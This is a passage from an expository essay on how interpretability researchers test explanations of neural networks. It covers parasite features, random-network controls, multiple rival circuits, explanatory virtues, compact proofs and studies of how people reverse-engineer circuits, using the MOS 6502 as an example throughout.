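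This answer is reasonable, but it gives up some of what the test was supposed to provide. Engineers who disagree about whether the 6502 uses lookahead want to know how its carries travel, so it doesn't help them to learn that the chip implements both designs in some sense. They can settle the question because they agree beforehand on which wire is which.

### Linear maps that find false features

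A year later, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also find variables a network doesn't use. The paper begins with a thought experiment about a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Suppose one direction in a layer controls the verb, which is singular when the activation along that direction, *v*, is negative and plural when *v* is positive. Now add a neuron *g* that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Because *g* has no outgoing connections, the new model writes exactly what the old one did.

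Suppose, to simplify the arithmetic, that *v* is −½ for every singular subject. A map that uses the direction halfway between *g* and *v* lets a researcher swap the sum *g* + *v* without changing the difference *g* − *v*.

| | *g* | *v* | *g* + *v* | *g* − *v* | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −½ | −1½ | −½ | is |
| "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −½ | +½ | +1½ | is |
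| The man's sentence with the woman's sum | 0 | +½ | +½ | −½ | are |

After the swap, the model continues the man's sentence with "are". The inert neuron supplied the difference between the sentences and the verb direction changed the output, but only the researcher's swap connected them. The swap makes it look as though the model stores the subject's gender and uses it to choose between singular and plural. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

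Real models don't have neurons added for the purpose, but they often have directions that distinguish inputs in some way that plays no part in the task. A linear map can exploit these directions because of the form that a swap takes. If *h* is the layer's activations on the original input and *h*′ its activations on the other input, the swap produces

new activations = *h* + (**r** · (*h*′ − *h*)) **w**

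where **r** is the direction along which the map reads the difference and **w** is the direction along which it writes the change. A rotation has to use the same direction for both, so it can only compromise, as in the thought experiment. A general linear map can read along one direction and write mostly along another. The researchers proved that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs into two classes, another controls the output, and the classes are tight and far enough apart. They also proved a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

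They then looked for parasite features in two real models. The first task was the one from the thought experiment, without the added neuron. In a Pythia model that handles both gender and number correctly, they trained a map under which masculine subjects took singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. The map was a rotation followed by a general linear map on just two coordinates. Swaps made the intended verbs much more likely. This account is easy to reject, because the model doesn't write "the woman are" without intervention.

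The second task is more worrying because the account is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and an established benchmark for interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that it uses a carry. The test closely resembles the swap on the chip. 27 + 64 is 91 and needs a carry, while 18 + 11 does not, so swapping in the carry from 18 + 11 should turn 91 into 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that passed the test with high accuracy.

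Sutter and colleagues give good reasons to think that the model doesn't rely on this variable to add. When they removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after removing two random dimensions. On the 6502, by contrast, holding the carry wire at 0 spoils every sum that needs that carry. The researchers also trained maps to make the supposed carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9, and every map worked at least 96.6% of the time. A carry in two-digit addition is worth 10, so a method that can also find a carry worth 7 provides poor evidence that the model uses one worth 10.

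The removal experiment is less conclusive by itself, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. These results also don't rule out a carry that Llama stores in a non-linear form. Another problem is that a parasite feature is defined as joining two directions that are "causally independent" in the model's normal operation, a phrase the researchers admit they use informally. In an earlier dispute about similar cases, some researchers argued that an intervention can pass through an inactive part of a network without being misleading. The case against the carry is strong mainly because of the nine absurd variants, which don't depend on how anyone defines independence.

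### Controls for a network that has learned nothing

The nine variants served as a control, a test in which a sound method should find nothing. Neuroscientists learned the value of such controls from a 2009 study in which a group put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals seemed to predict the answers. Scanners measure so many small regions that a few will pass a statistical test by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

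Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a more serious version of the same problem. They replaced the weights of BERT, a language model, with random numbers and then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns of activation still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. A standard statistical correction removes the correlations. Other false findings survive the correction because they are much stronger than chance. They look unimpressive only when compared with an equally strong result from a random network.

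Their remedy is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. A finding about the trained network counts only if it is clearly stronger than the results from the copies. Twenty copies can be enough for a conventional significance test, because if training made no difference, the chance of the trained network beating all of them would be at most 1 in 21, just under 5%. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or use a partly trained network, depending on which alternative they want to rule out. The non-linear maps in the Pythia experiment would fail this comparison, since the random models already scored 100% and no trained model could do better.

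Random networks are probably a weaker control for parasite features. Training produces a direction that switches verbs between singular and plural, so a map that uses it could do much better on the trained model than on random copies and still be wrong about what the direction is for. Testing an absurd account on the same trained network, as with the carry worth 7, is more likely to expose the error.

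Researchers can also evaluate the tests on systems whose workings are already known. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) did this with more than thirty measures of how good an explanation is. Their ten simulated systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, and the MOS 6502, whose transistors they matched both to gates and to instructions. For each system they wrote a correct explanation and several subtly wrong ones, then checked whether each measure could distinguish the correct one from the rest. Measures based on outputs, correlations or the information in a system's states were unreliable. The most reliable measures all involved interventions.

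Interchange accuracy still missed four of six errors that the researchers had planted to be hard to detect. One reason is that it checks only the final output, so an account can be wrong about an intermediate step and still pass. Another is that it doesn't test parts that the account leaves out. Suppose somebody claims that the 6502's ADC instruction adds a byte to the accumulator, without mentioning the carry flag. If the flag is 0 in every test, the claim will pass any number of swaps on the carry wires. Setting the flag to 1 refutes the claim by changing the result from 72 to 73.

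Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a measure for which researchers also intervene on the parts an account treats as irrelevant. The measure is the average difference between the predicted and actual results over many random interventions. It detected all six planted errors, but only four without the check on omitted parts. About 30 interventions were enough for most of the systems, but rare errors take more to find. If an account is wrong in one case out of a hundred, a researcher needs about 300 random interventions to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

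The researchers built all the alignment maps in this study by hand, using what they already knew about each system. They acknowledge that someone could pass their measure by making the map complicated enough. For a trained network, people usually find a map by training the map itself until the swaps produce the results that the proposed algorithm requires. A high score on more swaps of the same kind then partly results from that training, so inputs of a new kind, such as unfamiliar names, are a harder test.

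## Choosing between explanations that pass the same tests

Sometimes several explanations of a system pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how often this happens by training networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output, learned XOR perfectly. The researchers wanted to know which simpler logic gates it combines to compute XOR, and which neurons act as those gates.

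They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible circuit on its own and kept the 85 that still computed XOR. They then listed every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. This gave an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all. Starting from the algorithm, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that behaved like those gates. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

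### How one circuit gets many readings

An example from the paper's appendix shows where some of these explanations come from. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the inputs in the same order:

| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off below the middle (NAND) | Cut-off above the middle (NOR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | highest | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | lowest | 0 | 0 |

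Either neuron can therefore be read as a NAND gate or a NOR gate, depending on where the researcher puts the cut-off. The network needs one of each to build XOR. In 12 of the circuit's 24 readings, the first neuron is the NAND gate and the second is the NOR gate, and in the other 12 they are swapped. By the researchers' definition, these are incompatible explanations. But someone allowed to use ordinary numbers could say that both neurons become less active as the number of 1s rises, and wouldn't have to choose. So there are so many readings partly because the researchers accepted only logic gates.

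There are also many rival circuits, so that can't be the whole problem. The totals grow quickly with network size. The median network had 38 readings with two neurons in each of its two middle layers, and about 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. Perhaps computing more gates leaves fewer parts of the network unused. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

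Researchers have since found the same problem in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with few parts in common can reproduce a network's behaviour on one task. A large network has so many possible combinations of connections that some very different ones are bound to produce nearly the same output. If the network's top answer scores well above the others, the small difference in output doesn't change the answer.

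It is less clear whether such circuits are rivals. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that changing the inputs while keeping the task the same produced different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. These could be samples of a single mechanism with redundant parts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. These can't all be right about how the network does the task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

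### Does an explanation have to be unique?

A transistor-level explanation of the 6502 is compatible with a program-level one because they simplify the chip in different ways. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but disagree about the algorithm or its location.

One response is to accept all the explanations that pass the same tests. On the pragmatic view associated with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, an explanation has to be useful for some purpose, such as predicting or controlling the system, and several explanations can be. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different basic quantities and make identical predictions. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that explanations of a network can fit the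 observed data equally well and still diverge without limit on new data. So even someone who only wants predictions has a reason to care which explanation is right.

Another response is to ask whether the explanations differ at all. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two interpretations as equivalent if every system that implements one also implements the other. For example, "the carry is 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1" and "the carry is 0 when at least two of the three bits are 0" are equivalent. Ripple carry and lookahead are not equivalent, because a chip can use one without the other.

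Nobody can examine every system that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They alter parts of a network outside the circuit that performs a task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. Then they check whether the network's internal states resemble those of its altered copy more than those of a second network. The score ranges from 0, when the copy is always closer, to near 1, when the copy is closer only about half the time and the two networks are therefore indistinguishable.

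They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They had built the networks by hand to use six known methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs that used the same method scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. Researchers can therefore use the test to tell that two networks work differently without knowing how either works. But they have to know which parts lie outside the circuit, and if several circuits fit equally well, that choice is as uncertain as before.

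### Accuracy, simplicity and other virtues

When the tests don't single out one explanation, researchers can ask which of the survivors is best. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect criteria from the philosophy of science, which they call explanatory virtues, and give formulas for many of them. The simplest is accuracy, the probability that an explanation *E* gives to the observed data:

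accuracy = P(observed data | *E*)

Success on new data, which they call fruitfulness, has the same formula, except that the data must be new to whoever devised the explanation. Suppose a researcher has seen the chip turn 40 and 20 into 60, 64 and 3 into 67, and 16 and 1 into 17. "It adds" is perfectly accurate, but so is "it takes the OR of each pair of bits", because no column in these binary sums contains two 1s. The second explanation is also simpler, since it needs no carries. The chip then turns 45 and 27 into 72, which rules out the second explanation, because the OR is 63.

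Unification is about whether an explanation connects observations that would otherwise look like coincidences. Suppose ten sums that all need the carry into the 16s column come out 16 too low. One engineer suspects a broken wire, and another suspects a separate fault in each sum. Suppose each suspicion, before anyone looks, gives any one sum a 50% chance of being wrong. They then fit each sum equally well. But the broken wire makes all ten fail together with probability 1/2, while separate faults do so with probability 1/1,024. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure the difference as

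log₂ [P(all the data | *E*) ÷ product of P(each observation | *E*)]

which is 9 bits for the wire and 0 for the separate faults. They call this co-explanation when they calculate it on actual observations, and unification when they average it over the observations that the explanation leads one to expect.

Simplicity is harder to define. It can mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description in bits, or the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. These measures can give different results. For example, the addition of two bytes can be described accurately by a table of all 65,536 sums, or by an eight-row rule for a single column, applied eight times from right to left with the carry passed on each time.

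- Counting things gives no clear result. The table is one thing or 65,536 things, depending on whether its entries count separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this measure is slippery.
- Description length clearly favours the rule. Each sum takes nine bits, so the table needs 589,824. The rule needs two bits for each of its eight rows, or 16 in all, and a sentence of instructions that might take another thousand.
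- The shortest program barely distinguishes them, because a short program can use the rule to print the whole table.

Description length fits the intuition best here. The table lists all the answers without showing how the chip computes them, whereas the rule shows where each bit comes from. The rule also extends to larger numbers. A table for two-byte numbers would need more than four billion entries, but the rule would still need only eight rows, applied sixteen times.

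Description length may also help researchers decide how long a sparse autoencoder's list of features should be. A longer list can describe an activation pattern with fewer features, but identifying each feature takes more bits (10 in a list of 1,024 features and 20 in a list of about a million). Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that minimising the total number of bits is a principled way to choose the length and avoids splitting features unnecessarily.

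Finally, an explanation should be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. If someone can change its details without making it fit worse, the data gave no reason for those details. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would raise the value of

log(accuracy) − complexity

The table does badly by this standard. Changing one entry spoils one sum, and a researcher who has checked 100 random sums will almost certainly have missed it. Changing one bit of the rule, so that two 1s with no carry give a sum bit of 1 instead of 0, spoils every sum in which some column has that pattern, which is 58,975 of the 65,536. The first or second check will probably expose the error.

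A brute-force explanation lists or simulates everything and compresses nothing, which makes it the extreme case of an accurate explanation with no simplicity. For a neural network, it could be a record of every calculation between input and output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that this is a valid explanation but not a good one, partly because it makes no new predictions. That is true of a record, but a simulator correctly predicts the result of any new input, so it would get a perfect score for fruitfulness by their formula. The simulator lacks compression, though, and its user can predict a result only by running it.

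### Which parts belong in a network circuit

Researchers who look for network circuits have three criteria of their own, from a 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues of how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "John gave the drink to" with the right name. Let *M* be the whole network, *C* the proposed circuit and *F* the score on the task. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe them, the criteria are:

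- Faithfulness: *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*), so the circuit alone does about as well as the whole network. This is only behavioural faithfulness.
- Completeness: after removing any set of the circuit's parts from both, the circuit and the network still score about the same.
- Minimality: for every part of the circuit, there is some situation in which removing it makes a large difference. The situation may be one in which other parts are already missing.

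Completeness matters when a network has backups. Suppose a network can do a task whenever part R and at least one of parts P and Q are intact, and it also has many parts that do nothing for the task.

| Part removed | Whole network | Circuit of P and R | Circuit of P, Q and R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | works | works | works |
| P | works | fails | works |
| R | fails | fails | fails |

The circuit of P and R and the circuit of Q and R are both faithful, so we can't choose between them on faithfulness alone. Neither is complete, because the network still works when either P or Q is removed, while each circuit fails when it loses whichever of the two it contains. Only the circuit with all three parts passes both tests. It is also minimal, because Q becomes essential once P is gone.

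Here the criteria agree on one answer, but in many networks they conflict. Suppose a network scores 100 points, of which three large parts contribute 25 each and 25 small parts contribute one each, and a researcher treats a difference of more than five points as large. Minimality then rules out every small part, because none makes a difference of more than one point. But the three large parts score only 75, so they aren't faithful on their own. A circuit needs at least 20 of the small parts to get within five points of the full score, which makes it not minimal. No circuit in this network meets all three criteria, so the researcher has to decide whether a short list of parts or an accurate one matters more. Checking completeness also takes a lot of computation, since a circuit with 20 parts has more than a million subsets to remove.

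### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

A good explanation of the 6502's adder makes it easier to prove that the adder works. Without one, an engineer has to test all 131,072 combinations of two bytes and a carry-in. An engineer who knows that the chip uses ripple carry can check the addition rule's eight input combinations in each of the eight columns and confirm that each carry goes to the next column. Those 64 checks and a short argument cover every sum. If the chip used lookahead instead, the engineer would find that the carries don't go where the argument requires, and the proof would fail.

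*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses this idea to score explanations of neural networks. The researcher uses an explanation to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so wherever the explanation omits details or is imprecise, the program has to use the worst case. A good explanation gives a guarantee close to the true accuracy (a tight bound) with little computation (a compact proof).

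Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, a component that weights its inputs and passes on the mixture. The researchers found that increasing a number by one multiplied its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number dominated the mixture and the head copied it to the output. They then wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees.

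| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force: run all 16.8 million inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of how the head weighs and copies numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof works because a head of this kind only mixes its inputs, so if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on inputs that combine them. This proof takes about four million times less compute than brute force and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The proof that takes the least compute relies on the most detailed explanation, and its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation doesn't match the weights exactly. With the same amount of compute, leaving out one trick based on how the network's components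 vary reduced the guarantee to 34.9%.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. When they replaced several of the network's matrices with simpler approximations, each error was small, and in practice the errors did not build up. But the researchers could not explain why, so their proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual total error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation. If so, a correct account of a network's main mechanism could still yield a guarantee too weak to be useful.

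### How a network multiplies permutations

Compact proofs soon helped with a real disagreement. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways. Doing one permutation after another gives a third, called their product. Several research teams trained small networks to name the product of any two permutations, then tried to work out how the networks did it.

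Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix ρ(*a*) to each permutation *a* so that multiplying matrices corresponds to multiplying permutations. On this account, the networks store such matrices, compute ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*), and compare the result with the matrix of each possible answer.

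Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They concluded that the neurons detect membership of certain sets of permutations, called cosets. For example, one neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second. The two cancel when the product of the permutations moves object 1 to place 5, so a total of 0 indicates that the product belongs to that coset. Twenty-five such cosets, one for each pair of object and place, are enough to identify any permutation.

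Stander and colleagues supported this with interventions. Reversing the sign of either number alone reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only cancellation matters. They also made the more surprising prediction that replacing negative totals with positive ones would help, because the neurons turn negative totals into 0, which makes them look like cancellations. With the negative totals replaced, the network's error measure fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion.

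A year later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both accounts were partly right. The neurons use the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described, but only through the way the matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. In the simplest case there are five vectors, and a permutation of five objects rearranges the vectors in the same way as it rearranges the objects. Many permutations leave a given vector in the same place, so a neuron that responds to that vector gives the same value for all of them, which produces the cosets.

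The new account also explains why the right answer gets the highest score. The score of a candidate answer *z* for the product *xy* depends only on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, where *x*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *x*. When *z* is correct, this expression is the permutation that moves nothing, whatever *x* and *y* are. An idealised network that works this way gets every product right if it gets one right, so a single run is enough to check it. The rest of the proof measures how far the real network departs from the ideal one.

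Wu and colleagues tried the proofs on 100 networks. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average, and their proof took 0.75. Their proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. Many of the networks in that half departed from the account in specific ways, such as missing some of the neurons it requires. The best proof they could build from the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network.

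The poor guarantee doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such a result is only weak evidence against an explanation, and that they may have been too pessimistic in turning the account into a proof. They also repeated the earlier interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results again tended to support it. In this case, then, passing the interventions was only weak evidence for the account. Its successor had strong evidence because it yielded a tight guarantee.

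Compact proofs have not yet scaled to large models. In 2024 researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to construct proofs from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that uses one list of features to describe several layers. On a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model, because current crosscoders leave too much unexplained. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a related method to guarantee that a mechanism found on one input also operates on similar inputs, and demonstrates it on artificial transformers with up to four layers.

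### Signs of truth or matters of convenience?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that explanatory virtues are reliable signs of truth. A sceptic drawing on van Fraassen could reply that these virtues only make an explanation easier to use. Which view is right probably depends on the virtue.

Success on new data is good evidence that an explanation is true, because nobody can adjust it to fit results they haven't seen. Being hard to vary is also evidence, because such an explanation can't easily be adjusted to hide an error, so an error would soon have shown up. A compact proof that gives a tight bound on a model's performance is evidence too. The bound holds whether or not anybody finds the explanation helpful, and the explanation can shorten the proof only if the weights have the structure it relies on. None of this shows that an explanation is the only good one, since a different explanation might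 allow an equally good proof.

Simplicity is a weaker guide. Ripple carry has a shorter description than lookahead, so an engineer who always preferred the shorter explanation would be right about the 6502 but wrong about a chip with a lookahead adder, and checking ordinary sums would not reveal the mistake. Simplicity is a reliable guide only if whatever produced the system also favoured simplicity. Chip designers often do, because extra gates cost money.

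Training may also favour simplicity, judging by a result from Wu and colleagues. Two of the sets of matrices that the permutation networks can use contain matrices of the same size, but the networks learn one set much more often. The smallest complete circuit for that set needs 25 neurons, while the other needs 100. Across all the sets, networks most often learned those that rearrange the fewest vectors and so need the fewest neurons. Matrix size didn't predict how often networks learned a set. This supports using simplicity as evidence, but only if researchers measure the kind of simplicity that training favours, which may differ from what makes an explanation short for a reader.

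Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then choosing the least complex explanation that reaches it. This procedure doesn't require simplicity to be a sign of truth. Scientists who work with noisy data often trade accuracy for simplicity, because a complicated theory may be fitting the noise. A trained network's weights are known exactly, so researchers can measure an explanation's faithfulness separately from its simplicity. Gauderis and colleagues add that complexity depends on the reader's goals, prior beliefs and computing ability, so two people could follow the same procedure and rightly choose different explanations of the same network.

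## What a human reader needs from an explanation

A correct explanation can be useless to the person who asked for it. A player who wants to know why the score is 72 would learn nothing useful from the 6502's netlist and a recording of its voltages, but "You had 45 and caught something worth 27" would be enough. An explanation's truth depends only on the chip and the game, but its usefulness also depends on what the person wanted to know and how much they can keep in mind at once.

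### 72 rather than what?

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question has a topic, the fact that puzzles the questioner, and a contrast class, which contains the topic and the alternatives the questioner has in mind. It also has a relevance relation, which fixes what kind of reason the questioner wants, such as an earlier event or a purpose. A different contrast can call for a different answer. For example, Eve's offer of an apple explains why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, but only his motives explain why he ate it rather than refusing it.

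If the topic is that the score is 72, the answer depends on the contrast and on who is asking:

| Who asks | Why 72 rather than 71? | Why 72 rather than a blank screen? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player | The thing you caught was worth 27 points, not 26 | The console is on and the game has started |
| Programmer | The byte called "bonus" holds 27 | After storing the score, the program turns it into two digits and displays them |
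| Chip repairer | Both inputs to the adder's 1s column are 1; if either were stuck at 0, the sum would be 71 | The processor has power and a clock signal, and the chip that draws the picture works |

An answer from one column doesn't work in the other. The console would also be on if the score were 71, and a bonus of 27 doesn't prevent a blank screen. Even a small change in the contrast can change which answer works. The CLC instruction helps explain why the score is 72 rather than 73, but not why it is 72 rather than 71, because leaving it out could never have produced 71.

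The rows differ because the three people want different kinds of reason. Van Fraassen illustrates this with a tower whose height explains the length of its shadow. In one version of the story, the owner chose the height so that the shadow would reach a certain terrace, so the shadow explains the height. Similarly, a bonus of 27 usually explains a score of 72, but if somebody asks why the game's designer chose 27, the explanation may be that it brings the score to 72.

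Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours the fact being explained over the alternatives, and how it compares with other answers. An answer can favour that fact while making it less probable. In one of his examples, ten outcomes each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer lowers the probability of the outcome that occurred to 0.090, but lowers each of the other nine to less than 0.001.

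One answer can also make another irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that rejected women more often than men, but only because women tended to apply to departments that rejected a larger share of all applicants. Once we know that Janet applied to study history, the fact that she is a woman doesn't help explain her rejection. But van Fraassen says an answer can have this effect only on another answer to the same question. The repairer's answer therefore doesn't make the player's irrelevant, even though what the player caught makes no difference once the adder's inputs are fixed, because the player wasn't asking about those inputs. So a more detailed answer is not automatically a better one.

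### Could anything count as an explanation?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen places no limits on the relevance relation, so almost anything can explain almost anything. In their example, someone who believes in astrology asks why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year. If the influence of the stars counts as relevant, a true description of the planets' positions is an answer. A horoscope could explain a score of 72 in the same way.

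Lloyd and Anderson (*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, 1993) reply that this misreads van Fraassen, who wrote that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science limits which factors can be relevant, and the questioner's interests select among them. Van Fraassen would therefore reject the astrologer's question instead of answering it.

Kitcher and Salmon argued that if van Fraassen defends himself this way, by limiting the relevance relation, he has to admit that theories can have an objective virtue besides agreeing with what we observe, which he denies. Lloyd and Anderson answer that people can identify objective relations only through their best theories. They accept that this means someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astrology should not reject the question.

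That result is uncomfortable, but it causes little trouble for the 6502 because an engineer can test whether a fact is relevant. Changing the bonus from 27 to 26 changes the score to 71, while running the same program when the stars are in different positions leaves the score the same. The questioner's interests determine which relevant facts belong in the answer, but they can't make an irrelevant fact relevant.

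### Groups that fit in the mind

An answer can be true and relevant but still too much to take in. If the repairer asks how the adder gets from its inputs to 72, a full reply lists two input bits, a carry in, a sum bit and a carry out for each of eight columns, or 40 bits in all. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in immediate memory, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan lowered the estimate to about four. But an item can be a familiar group, which Miller called a chunk. Someone who knows what a one-bit adder does can treat it as one item and follow the addition a column at a time, remembering little more than the current carry.

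The choice of group boundaries affects how easily a reader can understand a system. Take an eight-bit adder built directly from the formulas for the sum and the carry, with two XOR gates, two AND gates and an OR gate in each column. If an engineer divides its 40 gates into a left half and a right half, only one wire, a carry, connects the groups. If the engineer instead puts all the XOR gates in one group and everything else in the other, fifteen wires connect them, because each column sends one signal from its XOR gates to an AND gate, and seven carries go back the other way. Both descriptions have two groups and include every gate, so a simplicity measure that counts parts gives them the same score. But only the left-right division lets a reader understand one group while remembering just one thing about the other.

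Programmers rely on familiar groups too. In an experiment that Ben Shneiderman published in 1976, people memorised a working program and one with shuffled lines. Experienced programmers recalled far more of the working program than beginners did, but had little advantage with the shuffled one. Elliot Soloway and Kate Ehrlich reported in 1984 that advanced programmers were much better than novices at filling in a missing line when the program followed the usual conventions, but lost most of this advantage when it didn't, such as when a variable called "max" held the smallest number so far. A wrong name does so much harm because readers use names to skip the details. For example, anyone who accepted the label "brightness transistors" for the five tuned transistors in the 6502 would have no reason to examine them again.

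### How people recover function from a netlist

Security specialists often have to work out what a chip does from its netlist, for instance to check that a manufacturer hasn't added anything malicious. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2020) recorded how people do this. Participants worked on a netlist of 4,653 components, with no names and no boundaries between modules. They had to remove a watermark, a hidden signature that lets a designer prove that somebody copied a circuit. They could inspect components on screen and write scripts to analyse them.

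All eight students in the study succeeded, with scores of 97% to 100%, but the researchers had chosen them for scoring above 95% on the exercises in a 14-week course, so their success is poor evidence of how other people would do. They took 254 minutes on average, and the fastest took 169, close to the 162 minutes of an expert with five years' experience. The students also had a published description of the watermarking scheme. Only 54 of the components were related to it, and the students didn't have to find out what the rest of the circuit was for. Becker and colleagues say that reverse engineers usually have such a narrow aim, which fits van Fraassen's view that an explanation answers a particular question.

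On average, the students spent 12% of their time finding 50 components that might contain the watermark, 58% working out which 30 of them did, and 30% removing it. They inspected almost half of the components they checked by hand during that first 12%. Inspecting individual components mainly helped them decide where to search, and testing their guesses took much longer.

The fastest student broke the problem into pieces and was already planning the removal while checking the candidates. The slowest, who took 398 minutes, wrote more complicated algorithms and spent over an hour on a difficulty that took the fastest ten minutes. Programming skill doesn't explain the gap, since 73% of the slowest student's scripts were free of syntax errors, compared with 47% of the fastest student's. The fastest student also had the highest working memory score (126, compared with 108 for the slowest), but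 the group was too small to establish a connection between working memory and speed.

Later work offers some evidence that memory matters. *The anatomy of hardware reverse engineering* (Wiesen, Becker and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,445 log entries from an expert and eight top students, and suggests that success may depend on both expertise and cognitive ability. *Designing a Hardware Reverse Engineering Course* (2026) describes a study of 38 students, which found that working memory and processing speed limited performance. The teachers couldn't change either, so they added lectures before each assignment to give students the background knowledge they lacked.

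Experts are hard to recruit, so Becker, Walendy and colleagues turned circuit analysis into a game in *REVERSIM* (2023). Walendy, Becker and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of 41 people playing it in *I see an IC* (2024). Of these, 28 had studied electrical or computer engineering. Each of six puzzles showed a small circuit with three switches and two outputs. The player had to set the switches so that every light bulb lit up and no danger sign received power.

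Players traced signals forwards from the switches and backwards from the outputs, and spent more time going backwards. In one puzzle, tracing back from the bulb was enough to determine all three switches. Players who began at the bulb looked at each part of that path for 1.44 seconds on average during the first 20 seconds, compared with 0.99 seconds for players who began at the danger sign. In another puzzle, players gave a great deal of attention to a gate hidden by an ink blot, although they could solve the puzzle without knowing what the gate did.

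Players could retry after a wrong answer, and three switches have only eight settings, so they could solve a puzzle by trial and error. Solving one is therefore weak evidence that a player understood the circuit.

### The feeling of understanding

People's sense of having understood is not much better evidence. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", people's belief that they understand how something works more deeply than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* summarises their method. Participants learned a seven-point scale of understanding and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again.

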